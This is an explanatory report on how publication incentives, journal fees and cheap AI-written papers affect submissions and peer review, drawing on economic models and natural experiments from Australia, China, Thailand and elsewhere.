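# Publication incentives, AI-written papers and how journals handle the surge in submissions

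## How papers earn careers for authors and money for publishers

Researchers put their findings on record by sending papers to journals, where an editor, advised by other specialists, decides whether to publish them. Other researchers read a published paper and build on it. The paper also goes on its author's list of publications, which universities consult when deciding on hiring, promotion and pay. Many publishers collect a fee for each paper they accept. AI systems have now made papers much easier to produce, and critics argue that this, combined with the incentives to publish, rewards large numbers of papers with little value, including correct solutions to problems that hardly anyone needed solved. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on who does the work at a journal and when the publisher gets paid.

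### From submission to publication

Most journals handle papers in much the same way. *Understanding the publication process*, from the non-profit publisher PLOS, describes seven stages. First, a technical editor checks that the submission is complete (blurry figures and missing ethics statements are common faults). Then an editor who knows the subject reads the paper and judges whether it fits the journal's scope and could meet its standards. If not, the editor turns it down without consulting anyone outside the journal, which is called a desk rejection.

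Papers that pass initial screening go to peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the manuscript and recommend what to do with it. The editor makes the decision, and can accept the paper, ask for small or large revisions, invite the authors to rework and resubmit it, or reject it. A revised version usually returns to the same editor, who either decides alone or consults the reviewers again. After acceptance, the publisher's production staff typeset the paper and publish it.

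Publishers pay for very little of the expert work in this process. Authors receive no fee from the journal, and reviewers are volunteers. According to Taylor & Francis' *An editor’s guide to the peer review process*, journals usually ask for a review within three or four weeks, but few can enforce the deadline. The publisher thanks its reviewers with 30 days of free access to its journals, a 30% discount on books and, on request, a certificate. Editors may also be volunteers or work part-time, particularly at small journals. Most of the people who earn a wage from publishing are the publisher's own staff, while universities cover much of the remaining cost through the salaries of authors and reviewers.

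Under the same guide, an editor at Taylor & Francis needs at least two independent reports before accepting a research paper, but can reject one with none. Accepting a paper therefore takes the time of an editor and at least two reviewers, while the editor can reject one alone. When submissions rise faster than the supply of willing reviewers, desk rejection is the obvious way for an editor to save reviewers' time.

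Josh Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, a platform through which many journals receive manuscripts, argues in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that peer review also relies on trust that authors produced their work and can defend it. Reviewers examine a paper's argument, but they have no routine way to find out whether the named author wrote it or understands it. Paper mills exploit this. They are businesses that produce papers for researchers who need publications, or sell them authorship. The papers have typically been fake, but Dolores-Cuenca warns in *A new type of paper mill* (2026) that AI could soon let a mill sell correct mathematics.

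### What a paper is worth to its author

A publication count is the number of papers credited to a researcher or an institution, used as a measure of merit. At Tribhuvan University, the largest in Nepal, this count directly affects who becomes a professor. *When promotion becomes a bounty on publications* (Gautam, 2026) reports that a candidate for a professorship in open competition needs a doctorate, ten years of teaching and at least ten articles in recognised journals, five of them as principal author. A candidate for associate professor needs six articles, three as principal author. The university then scores candidates out of 100, with 70 marks for publications, 20 for teaching experience and 10 for the interview. The principal author of an article receives full marks for it and the corresponding author 70%, while any other authors divide what is left.

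Tribhuvan disregards articles in journals it considers predatory or fraudulent, and articles whose text overlaps too heavily with existing work. Neither safeguard would stop a paper that is original and sound but trivial, which is the kind at issue here.

Other universities count papers differently, which changes how much an extra paper helps. Under Qassim University's *Executive Regulations for the Articles of Academic Promotions* (2024), a Saudi assistant professor needs four "research units" to become an associate professor, and an associate professor needs six to become a full professor. A single-author paper counts as one unit. Two authors get half a unit each, and in larger teams the principal investigator gets half and everyone else a quarter. A researcher who always wrote with one other person would therefore need eight papers for the first promotion, and one who was only ever a co-author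 in larger teams would need sixteen. Both figures assume the journals rank highly enough for the university to waive its requirement for some sole-authored work. Three reviewers then assess the papers, and a candidate with enough units can still fail.

Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, gathered 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Weighting countries by their numbers of researchers, they estimate that 61% of policies use the number of publications as a criterion and 77% use at least one qualitative measure of research, such as a description of its effect on society. These figures cover only what the policies mention, and a committee whose policy lists publication counts may give them a great deal of weight or almost none.

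Some departments count only papers in journals they rate highly. Under Kent State University's *Ratings Criteria of Research for Promotion to Full Professor*, a candidate can earn the top rating for career output with eight papers in journals rated "A" or above, including one at "A+", or with five papers if two are at A+. A second A+ paper therefore reduces the total required by three, which is a fairly strong incentive to pursue quality, at least as measured by journal prestige.

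Cash bonuses put an explicit price on a published paper. The amount often depends on the journal's quartile, which is based on its rank in a database among journals in its field, usually by citations. Q1 is the top quarter and Q4 the bottom. Under St. Xavier's University, Kolkata's *Faculty incentive Policy 2026* (2026), a paper earns ₹25,000 in a Q1 journal and ₹10,000 in a Q4 journal, so three Q4 papers earn more than one Q1 paper. The university takes the money back if the author or journal withdraws the paper. Bowling Green State University's *Faculty Professional Development Research Incentive Program*, in Ohio, has a steeper scale, from $500 to $2,500 per article, and pays in research funds. In the Philippines, University of Southern Mindanao's *Revised Policies in Granting of Publication Incentive* provide 60,000 pesos for a Q1 paper. All of these schemes base the amount on the journal,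 so nobody at the university has to judge the paper.

Grant committees look at publication lists as well, and Dolores-Cuenca names grants alongside hiring and promotion among the decisions that bought papers can distort.

Universities want papers partly because rankings count them. ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities* (2026) includes an indicator based on the number of articles a university has in two indexes of the Web of Science database, with those in the social science index counting double. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2026* counts papers per scholar in Scopus, a rival database, and adjusts for subject. A university that wants to climb can press its staff to publish more. In its guide to publication incentives, *Panduan Insentif Top Tier EQUITY LPDP 2025* (2026), Universitas Indonesia says that publishing more articles in Q1 and Q2 journals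 raised its citations per faculty member, which helped it climb in the QS ranking from 296th in 2020 to 237th in 2024. This is the university's own explanation for its rise, but it shows why a university would pay for articles.

### When the money reaches the publisher

Journals traditionally relied on subscriptions from libraries and individual readers. Open-access journals are free to read, so they need other income. Many have an article processing charge (APC), a fee the publisher collects when it accepts a paper. FORRT's *Article Processing Charge (APC)* gives a range from about $300 to more than $10,000 at *Nature*. The author's employer or research funder typically pays, according to De Gruyter Brill's *Open Access Pricing*, and that publisher does not charge for submission.

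Some journals charge a submission fee, which authors pay even if the paper is rejected. Others charge neither authors nor readers. The University of California, in its guidance on funding publications, describes journals supported jointly by libraries and academic departments (usually called diamond open access), journals run by a university library, and journals that become free to read once subscriptions reach a revenue target. It also points out that most journals do not rely on charges to authors.

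These arrangements differ in how an extra paper affects a journal's finances. Suppose a journal receives 400 papers a year and accepts 100. Submissions then double, and the editors still accept a quarter.

| Funding | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| APC of $2,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Submission fee of $50 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Subscriptions or a fixed subsidy | unchanged | unchanged |

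In every case the editors now have 600 papers to reject where they had 300. The journal with an APC has the money to hire help, but it earns that money only by accepting papers, and its rejected authors pay nothing towards the cost of reading them. The journal with a submission fee earns the same whatever the editors decide, and the fee gives authors a reason to hold back a weak paper. The subsidised journal has twice the work and no new income. (A subscription publisher might use a fatter journal to argue for a higher price at renewal, so its indifference to volume is not perfect.)

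Preprint servers, such as arXiv and SSRN, operate outside this system. They post papers after light checks and without peer review, so that other researchers can read them at once. Authors can also send the same paper to a journal, and many do. A preprint alone would not satisfy the promotion rules at Tribhuvan or Qassim, which require journal articles. Servers still receive many of the papers headed for journals, and they screen them far less. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reports that arXiv, the largest preprint server, recently capped how many papers one person may submit.

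### What AI systems can produce in late 2026

A paper used to take its author weeks or months of work, which limited how many papers were written, however large the rewards. That work shrinks when authors use a language model for part of the research or writing (an AI-assisted paper), and nearly disappears when an AI system produces most or all of the content (an AI-generated paper).

The most capable systems now cover the whole research process. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that takes a research problem in machine learning, establishes the best existing results as a baseline, proposes a new method, writes and runs the code, drafts the paper and revises it against simulated peer review, all without human intervention. The project page displays 86 of its papers. People still chose the problems, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026)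 reports were taken from published papers, along with datasets and measures of success. It also describes a system in computational physics that ran for six days without scientific input from a person, searched about 11,000 papers and wrote a manuscript with three candidate findings. The system's built-in checks could show that the numbers were consistent, but not that the findings were true.

The best figures on price come from *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an automated system nine suggested topics in AI research and let it run for 417 hours. It wrote 166 complete papers, of uneven quality, at about $1,120 each including computing. Papers that need less computing cost far less. Wheeler (2026) reports in *Adventures in using AI to write papers* that he used spare credits on a $20-a-month subscription to write papers he had long meant to write about crime analysis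 and related subjects, and that only one took him more than a day.

### The claim in five links

Some people who build these systems share the critics' worry. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system called The AI Scientist and lists overloaded reviewers and noise in the literature among its risks. Dahl focuses on incentives, arguing that pressure to publish is intense and the barrier to entry has almost disappeared. This argument has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

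1. Institutions reward publication counts. The rules above are enough to show that many do. Whether the rewards change what researchers write is a further matter, and the best evidence comes from natural experiments, cases in which a country or university started or stopped paying for papers and researchers could compare output before and after.

2. AI cuts the cost of a paper. Experiments in producing papers by machine bear on this most directly, provided they record the human checking as well as the computing bill. AI does nothing to reduce the APC, however, and an author who has to pay one personally may find that it swallows the bonus.

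3. Authors respond by producing more papers. Submission counts from journals, conferences and preprint servers can show a rise, but a rise could also come from a growing number of researchers. Text analysis, which estimates how much of a paper a language model wrote, can tie AI use to the output of particular authors. Its weak point is that the keenest users may have been unusually productive already.

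4. Publishers gain from accepting the extra papers. The evidence is in publishers' accounts, and it has to include the expense of screening submissions and retracting bad papers alongside the fees.

5. The volume of papers grows faster than their value. This is the hardest link to test, because nobody has an agreed unit of value. Forensic studies can find the products of paper mills, and also formula papers, which run a standard analysis on a public dataset with one variable swapped for another. Expert reviewers can grade papers that machines wrote. Mathematics offers a cleaner case, since a proof can be entirely correct and still settle a question of no interest, and there the doubt about value stands apart from any doubt about truth.

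Economists use models to work out what authors and journals would do if papers took little effort to write and everyone pursued their own interest. This can reveal outcomes that the verbal argument misses. For instance, authors might spend the time they save on improving each paper, or editors might raise their standards until submitting more papers no longer helped authors. A model can show that such an outcome is possible under its assumptions, but data are needed to show which outcome has happened.

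The links can also fail separately, with different effects on the claim. If publishers lost money on the extra papers, authors who need a certain number of publications would still have reason to submit them, and journals without APCs would have to handle them without earning fees. If authors did not submit more papers when papers became easier to produce, there would be no surge for publishers' incentives to explain.

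## Models of what authors and journals do when papers become cheap

### The author's choice

An author gains from submitting a paper when the chance of acceptance (*p*) times the reward for publication (*B*) exceeds the cost of writing and submitting it (*c*):

*pB* > *c*

The reward is the money value of everything that publication brings the author, such as a bonus or a step towards promotion. Suppose a publication is worth $2,000 and a paper has a 5% chance of acceptance. Submitting it is worth $100 on average. If writing the paper would take $5,000 worth of the author's time, nobody would write it for this reward. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the paper becomes worth writing, and so does any other with more than a 2.5% chance of acceptance.

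The author could also spend the saved time improving the paper. Raising its chance of acceptance from 5% to 10% adds an expected $100, as much as a second paper with a 5% chance. But the second paper costs only $50, so an author with time for only one of these should improve the first paper only if that costs less than $50. An employer can make improvement more attractive by paying extra for quality instead of a flat rate per paper.

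Rejected papers usually go on to another journal, so *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) measures the reward for acceptance as the difference between the value of publishing in this journal (*V*) and what the author can expect from the next one down (*C*). If the decision is instant, the author submits when *p*(*V* − *C*) is at least as large as the submission fee, where *p* is the chance of acceptance. Having to wait makes submitting less attractive because it delays both publication in this journal and the chance to try the next one. The paper is already written, so the effort of writing it no longer discourages submission, and only the fee and the wait do. With five journals to try, a paper generates 1.94 submissions on average if each attempt leads to another half the time, and five if authors always try again.

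*Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of a research community that uses language models, illustrates how much resubmission can add to the number of submissions. In the tenth simulated year there were 193 submissions in the baseline, 364 when only the number of researchers grew, 489 with resubmission alone, and 867 with both. Growth in the number of researchers barely changed the work per reviewer (2.07 reviews each, against 2.25 in the baseline), because new researchers also review. AI adds papers without adding researchers, so reviewing capacity doesn't grow with submissions unless journals let AI do some of the reviewing.

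### Dilution at unchanged standards

Because reviewers make mistakes, a surge in weak submissions can make a journal worse even if its standards don't change. If a journal receives 300 good papers and 700 weak ones, and accepts 80% of the good papers and 10% of the weak ones, it publishes 240 good papers and 70 weak ones, so 23% of its papers are weak. If it then receives another 1,000 weak papers and accepts them at the same rate, it publishes 170 weak papers and the same 240 good ones, and the weak share rises to 41%. Its acceptance rate falls from 31% to 20.5%, so anyone who judges journals by their rejection rates would think it had become more selective.

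To keep the weak share at 23%, reviewers would have to accept only about 4% of weak papers. They might well accept more than 10%, because many reviewers won't object to a paper that answers a trivial question correctly when they have no error to point to. If they accepted 30% of weak papers, the weak share would be 47% before the surge and 68% after it.

The example also assumes that the journal has room for 100 more papers. If it could publish only 310 and chose at random among the 410 that passed review, it would leave out nearly 60 good ones.

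### When extra submissions pay the publisher

A publisher that relies on APCs earns an average profit per submission equal to the acceptance rate times the APC, minus the cost of handling the paper. Suppose the APC is $2,000 and handling costs $150. The publisher loses money on submissions if the journal accepts fewer than 7.5% of them. The extra weak papers in the dilution example have a 10% acceptance rate, so each one earns the publisher $50 on average.

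| | Papers published | Weak share | APCs less handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 310 | 23% | $470,000 |
| 1,000 more weak papers, same standards | 410 | 41% | $520,000 |
| 1,000 more weak papers, stricter review | 310 | 23% | $320,000 |

The publisher that protects its journal's quality ends up $200,000 worse off than the one that carries on as before. *Author-paid publication fees corrupt science and should be abandoned* (Morgan and Smaldino, 2025) objects to this kind of incentive, arguing that such fees encourage journals to publish low-quality research.

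Some publishers lose money on the extra papers, though. A selective journal that accepts 5% of them loses $50 per submission. To avoid the loss, it could lower its standards or offer rejected authors a transfer to a sister journal. If one in ten rejected papers ends up there at the same APC, the transfers bring in $190 per original submission and turn the $50 loss into a $140 gain, less the sister journal's handling costs. Cheap desk rejection would also help. If it brought average handling costs down to $20 a paper, the journal would break even at an acceptance rate of 1%.

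The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up* (2025) estimates the extra peer-review cost of the surge it discusses at $100 million. It also criticizes publishers who treat submissions as a measure of success for avoiding anything that might deter authors, including basic automated checks.

### Overworked reviewers and long shots

Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, modelled an elite journal that has room for a fixed share of all papers, and a "mega-journal" that publishes the rest. Each author has one paper and a rough idea of how good it is. An author submits to the elite journal if the chance of acceptance times the added reward (*v*) is at least the cost of submitting (*c*). The least confident author who submits therefore has an acceptance chance of *c*/*v*, which is 20% when the reward is five times the cost and 10% when it is ten times.

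They prove that a lower cost brings in more submissions, even though the journal can raise its standard in response. Suppose the cost fell and the same authors submitted as before. The journal would have to raise its standard until submitting was only just worthwhile for the least confident of them. But that would lower the other authors' chances too, and the journal would accept too few papers to fill its pages. It can't raise its standard that far, so submitting becomes worthwhile for some authors who previously stayed away.

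In this model, the elite journal always publishes the same number of papers, so the burden falls on reviewers, and the average quality of those papers could go up or down. The conclusion differs from that of the dilution example because Bergstrom and Gross fix the number of papers published, while the example fixes the odds of acceptance for each kind of paper.

Bergstrom and Gross then add a feedback loop. An editor with more papers must ask more of the best reviewers or turn to less suitable ones, which makes reviews less accurate. Less accurate reviews make it more attractive to submit papers with little chance of acceptance, so more authors submit and the reviewers' workload grows further. They think the loop is unlikely to continue until everyone submits everything, but it makes a surge larger and slower to fade. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) also assumes that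 errors grow with the reviewing load, and bases its formula on data from ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

When there are several elite journals, authors rejected by one can try another. In Bergstrom and Gross's numerical example, this raises the quality of published papers but increases the reviewing load, particularly when reviews are inaccurate and a rejection teaches the author little. Desk rejection helps authors, readers and reviewers when a journal has its own reviewers. Journals that share reviewers have less reason to desk-reject, because a journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets the whole benefit of the review while much of the burden falls on the others.

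The model must be applied to AI with some care because it assumes a fixed stock of papers. It describes where authors send work they already have and leaves out the new papers that AI makes possible. The delay in publishing elsewhere also discourages authors from trying the elite journal, and faster writing does not shorten that delay.

Journals could respond by reviewing papers in stages. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models a process in which peers drawn from the submitting authors sort papers by short summaries. Even if this sorting is twice as noisy as a full review, the modeled process accepts 90.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%. But the model leaves out low-effort submissions and authors who game the summaries, which are the main concerns in a flood of AI-generated papers.

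### A simulation of tenure

Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated how a surge in submissions would affect business school academics in the six years before their universities decide whether to give them a permanent post. The simulation has 30,000 academics and 100 journals in three tiers. In the main baseline, each academic writes about two papers a year and sends them to the top tier first. A paper moves down a tier if it fails peer review or collects three desk rejections.

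Jiang assumed that editors would keep sending roughly the same number of papers to reviewers during a surge. If submissions rise by a factor of *L*, a desk-rejection rate of *r* becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)/*L*. A top journal that desk-rejected 70% of papers would desk-reject 85% if submissions doubled.

In one scenario, a tenth of the academics use AI to write 20 papers a year. They average 35.3 acceptances over six years, while the average for everyone else falls from 4.55 to 3.53. In another, submissions rise tenfold, and an academic who still writes two papers a year averages 1.08 acceptances over the same period.

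The first scenario probably understates how much academics without AI would lose. Jiang describes journals as having a fixed capacity, but total acceptances rise from 136,350 to 201,273, probably because the formula limits how many papers pass the desk at each attempt, while authors respond to desk rejection by making more attempts. If journals had only 136,350 places and everyone's acceptances were cut by the same proportion, academics without AI would average about 2.4 papers.

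However, Jiang assumes that every paper in a tier has the same odds of acceptance, no matter who wrote it or how quickly. Much of the damage in the model comes from this assumption. If editors could pick out mass-produced papers even as well as the reviewers in the dilution example, academics who wrote two careful papers a year would lose much less.

Jiang also assumes that most academics never adopt AI, even though the rewards are very large. If all 30,000 academics wrote 20 papers a year and the number of places stayed fixed, each would be back at 4.55 acceptances despite writing ten times as many papers.

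### Selection for poor methods

Rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish can change research even if nobody deliberately pursues the rewards. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Labs can publish every new positive result but no new negative ones. Labs that put in more effort get fewer false positives but work more slowly. When an old lab closes, ten labs are drawn at random, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new lab that copies its methods with small random changes. Nobody cheats, but over many generations effort collapses and false findings come to outnumber true ones.

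The paper's formulas show why. A careful lab, with an effort of 75, wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses and gets a publishable result from 12.5% of its studies. For a careless lab, with an effort of 15, the figures are 20% and 26%. The careless lab also starts studies about 22% more often, so in total it publishes about two and a half times as much. However, 69% of its findings are false, against 36% for the careful lab. Speed accounts for only a small part of the gap in output, so if AI made careful work as fast as careless work, the careless lab would still publish about twice as much.

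Replication, in which a lab repeats a published study to check it, slowed the decline but did not stop it. The decline continued even when half of all studies were replications and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from that finding. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and those labs had the highest scores.

These results depend on publications being the main route to success. Smaldino and McElreath accept that a field may keep its standards if it also rewards important topics and the respect of colleagues. They also collected 44 reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and did not improve between 1960 and 2011. That fits the model, but researchers who misunderstood statistics could have produced the same record without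 these incentives.

The model is about false findings, so it doesn't directly cover correct solutions to minor problems. Smaldino and McElreath argue that the same pressure would favour shallow work over hard questions that take years, but they did not model this effect.

### Fees, waiting and caps

If the trouble is that papers now take little effort to write, a journal could make submission more burdensome. In 2005 two economists, Azar and Leslie, pointed out that slow decisions already do this to some extent, which discourages authors from submitting weak papers. *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (Cotton, 2013) found that when authors differ in how well they can bear fees and delays, a journal gets the best papers by combining moderate levels of both. A high fee turns away good papers by authors who are short of money, and a long delay turns away those by authors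 in a hurry. An *Online supplement* to the paper shows that the result also holds in Leslie's set-up, where paper quality varies continuously.

Waiting for a decision already deters some submissions, so a journal that uses AI to decide faster will attract more of them unless it raises its fee. Fourie points out that faster decisions also send rejected papers to the next journal sooner.

The timing of a fee strongly affects whether it deters submissions. The paper in the earlier example has a 5% chance of a $2,000 reward and costs the author $50. A $60 submission fee stops the author, because the attempt then costs $110 and is worth only $100. A $900 APC doesn't, even if the author pays it personally. It is due only after acceptance, so the attempt is worth 5% of $1,100, or $55, which is still more than the $50 cost. An APC therefore does very little to discourage papers with a small chance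 of acceptance, and even less when an employer pays it.

A submission fee selects the authors who most value the attempt, and they may not have the best papers. It may also just shift the reviewing to other journals. Fourie shows that a fee saves reviewers' time overall only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reviews. Bergstrom and Gross conjecture that if only one journal raises its submission costs, authors of strong papers may go elsewhere because they have little to fear from competition, while authors of weak papers may be attracted by the reduced competition.

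A submission cap works differently, because an author who uses a submission on one paper can't use it on another. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, supposes that an author has *M* papers ready and may submit *K* of them. If the papers' values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best *K* have an average value of 1 − (*K* + 1)/(2(*M* + 1)). With a cap of two, this average is 0.86 for an author with ten papers ready and 0.985 for an author with a hundred. So making papers easier to produce could improve what reviewers see, as long as a cap makes authors choose which to submit.

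This assumes that the extra papers are as good on average as the old ones. If they were all poor, the author would submit the same two as before. It also assumes that authors know which of their papers are best, and Lawford cites fairly encouraging evidence for this. Authors at one computer science conference gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance when only about 25% got in. At another, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. A cap only requires authors to rank their papers, which they seem to do decently even though they misjudge their chances of acceptance.

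Lawford also compares a cap with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. If the fee deterred every author equally, it would do better than the cap, since an author with five strong papers could submit all five. The cap can do better when some authors are more sensitive to the fee than others. In a simple case where each author has ten papers ready and the cap is two, it does so if the standard deviation of that sensitivity is about 15% of the average. The fee also has to keep rising to hold submissions steady as papers become more plentiful. By Lawford's formula, if half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the rest, a fee that matches a cap of two stops the sensitive half from submitting anything once everyone has eight papers ready. Neither a fee nor a cap limits the number of people who submit, so total submissions can still grow.

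### If employers discount publication counts

The examples so far keep the reward for a publication fixed, but employers might notice that publications have become more common and give each paper less credit. In the dilution example, the share of published papers that are good falls from 77% to 59%. An employer who cut the reward in proportion would pay about $1,500 instead of $2,000. The paper with a 5% chance of acceptance would then be worth about $76 to submit, which is still more than its $50 cost. AI cut the cost a hundredfold in this example, so the reward would also have to fall a hundredfold to deter submissions as much as before.

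Bergstrom and Gross suggest lowering the rewards for publishing in selective journals as one way to reduce the load on reviewers. Only the ratio of reward to cost matters in their model, so halving both changes nothing. They are unsure whether science would gain overall, because these rewards also motivate researchers to work hard and take risks. They also note that no journal can change the rewards alone.

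Giving every paper less credit has no effect where researchers compete on their relative counts. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the lab with the highest score among ten founds the next one, and halving every score leaves the same lab on top. Employers could also react by asking for 20 papers where they used to ask for ten, which would make extra papers more necessary. To remove the incentive, employers would have to change what they reward. For instance, they could read only a candidate's five best papers, so that a sixth would help only if it were better than one of the five.

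Fourie's *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* shows that a journal which rejects papers unread can reduce the value of its approval to employers who look at where a paper appeared, even if it lets through fewer weak papers. Some of the papers it rejects are good, and they raise the average quality of papers without its approval. Employers then learn less from publication about how a paper compares with those papers.

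If universities gave less credit for papers in the journal where 41% are weak, the publisher would eventually be affected too, because authors and their funders would have less reason to pay its APC. The publisher gained $50,000 from the surge, and with 410 papers a year, cutting the APC by about $120 would eliminate that gain.

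## What happens when institutions start or stop rewarding counts

The models assume that authors submit more papers when the rewards for publishing increase. Natural experiments test this assumption, though some separate the effect of the reward from other changes in the same years better than others.

### Submissions to *Science*

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) counted submissions to the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009 by the country of the first author, using the journal's own records. During that decade, 11 of the 30 countries in the study introduced a government scheme to raise academic output. China, South Korea and Turkey paid researchers cash for each paper published in certain journals. The bonus was worth about 7.5% of salary in Turkey and could be more than half in China. Six countries tied part of their universities' funding to publications,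 while Germany and Spain linked publications to individual salaries or promotion.

Submissions grew about 2.4-fold on average in the countries with new schemes and 1.6-fold in the other 19. Countries that were expanding their universities would have sent more papers anyway, so the main analysis adjusts for spending on university research, lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

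| New reward | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for each paper | +46% | −2% (−46% to +78%) |
| Funding for the university | +24% | +21% (−6% to +56%) |
| Salary or promotion | +12% | +34% (+11% to +63%) |

The figures for cash fit the models, in which larger rewards draw in weaker papers. The estimate for cash is much too imprecise to support the claim in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011) that bonuses had no effect on publication success. Its uncertainty range includes the whole range for salary and promotion, so the data can't establish that career rewards work and cash doesn't.

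The results on submissions are firmer, but they come from only three countries with cash schemes and two with career schemes. When Franzoni and colleagues replaced research spending with each country's total output of papers, the rise under cash bonuses shrank to about 28% and the rise under career rewards disappeared. Bonuses may increase total output, so this adjustment could remove part of a real effect. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test for causality. They also had no data on individuals, so they don't know whether more researchers were submitting to *Science* or the same ones were submitting more often.

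*Science* rejected more than nine in ten submissions over the decade, so most weak papers would have added to its workload without being published. Less selective journals are a better place to look for an increase in minor published work.

### Australia's funding formula

In 1995 Australia began to include publication counts in the formula for distributing some research money among its universities. According to *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004), a publication earned a university about A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 by 2002. A refereed article earned the same amount in a leading journal as in an obscure one. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler) notes that many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it.

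Butler divided journals into quarters by citations per paper and tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter. The table shows how those shares changed over two periods of equal length.

| Journals, by citations per paper | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
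| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

The formula did not apply to hospitals, government research agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, and Butler found no similar turning point in their output. New universities accounted for less than a third of the increase, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. This is fairly strong evidence that the formula raised output, particularly in less-cited journals. The comparison with CSIRO is imperfect because CSIRO was under growing pressure to find outside income in the same years, which could have reduced the number of papers it published.

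A database that adds journals can also make a country look more productive than it is. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018) raises this objection to a later report that Australian output had more than doubled between 2006 and 2016. The objection applies less to Butler, who used shares of the world total. If the database had simply added more Australian journals, the hospitals and government agencies should have gained as well.

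The argument over quality has been much fiercer. Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia fell from sixth to tenth place among 11 rich countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. But universities only started reporting their publications in 1993, and the formula only started counting them in 1995, so the formula can't have caused that fall. It might help explain why Australia then dropped further behind the country in ninth place.

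van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research both rose, and argued that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, set the two positions side by side and asked how they could differ so much. The argument later spread to Norway, whose formula takes some account of quality. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* disputes a claim that Norway's approach had worked better than Australia's.

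Both sides agree that Australia published more. Average citations can't show whether the formula also encouraged trivial papers, because a research system's best work can improve while the formula adds weak papers. Butler's own figures would fit this, since universities also gained ground in the most-cited journals.

### Cash in China and thresholds in Thailand

Before 2020, Chinese universities paid some of the world's largest publication bonuses. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 policies that 100 universities had issued since 1999. Payments ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from about $26,000 in 2008 to $44,000 in 2016. Payments for papers in less prestigious journals stayed flat or fell, as leading universities moved away from rewarding volume. Lower-ranked universities paid more for these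 papers despite their smaller budgets. In 2016 they paid an average of $1,661 for a paper in *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, compared with $401 at top-tier universities.

One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal between 2004 and 2009, and received more than half of the cash rewards the university paid in that period. Each paper reported new crystal structures he had found. Quan and colleagues criticise this as a way to collect bonuses quickly at the expense of longer projects, but they don't suggest that the structures were wrong. The case is a close precedent for the worry about correct solutions to minor problems, and a routine method and a flat payment for each result were enough to produce it without AI.

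They also credit the bonuses with China's rapid growth in publications, though they did not test whether universities that paid more published more. China's international papers increased nearly 18-fold between 1995 and 2013, but its research spending increased 34-fold, which could account for the growth by itself.

Powdthavee's *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?* (2026) has a better design. It examined 149,402 Thai papers from 2016 to 2025. Many Thai universities pay according to a journal's quartile, so a small difference in rank can make a large difference in reward. Chulalongkorn University offers up to 500,000 baht (about $15,000) in support for a paper in a Q1 journal and up to 300,000 baht for one in a Q2 journal. In 2019 the government reorganised higher education and put more emphasis on internationally visible research. If authors were aiming for the Q1 boundary, journals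 just above it should have more papers than a smooth curve through the other ranks would predict.

Powdthavee found no significant excess before 2019 and a substantial one afterwards. There was no such pattern in Singapore, where universities don't base explicit rewards on quartiles. The excess was modest, at about 1,575 papers between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 1% of the ten-year sample. The method can't distinguish a paper that nobody would otherwise have written from one that would have gone to a different journal, so the result is better evidence about where authors publish than about how much they write. Earlier work that Powdthavee reviews similarly found that UK economists published less in journals that an influential list had downgraded.

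### What researchers under pressure admit to

Some researchers respond to publication targets by buying papers. Times Higher Education's *Buy papers or lose your job* describes an investigation in Thailand that found 33 academics at eight institutions had violated publishing and research ethics. Investigations catch only some offenders, so anonymous surveys could in principle better estimate the total.

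For *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,200 doctors in training at 17 hospitals in southwest China between November 2022 and March 2023. Of these doctors, 53.7% admitted to at least one of seven kinds of misconduct. Buying or selling papers, having someone else write them, or writing them for others was admitted by 46.7%, and falsifying or fabricating research material by 49%.

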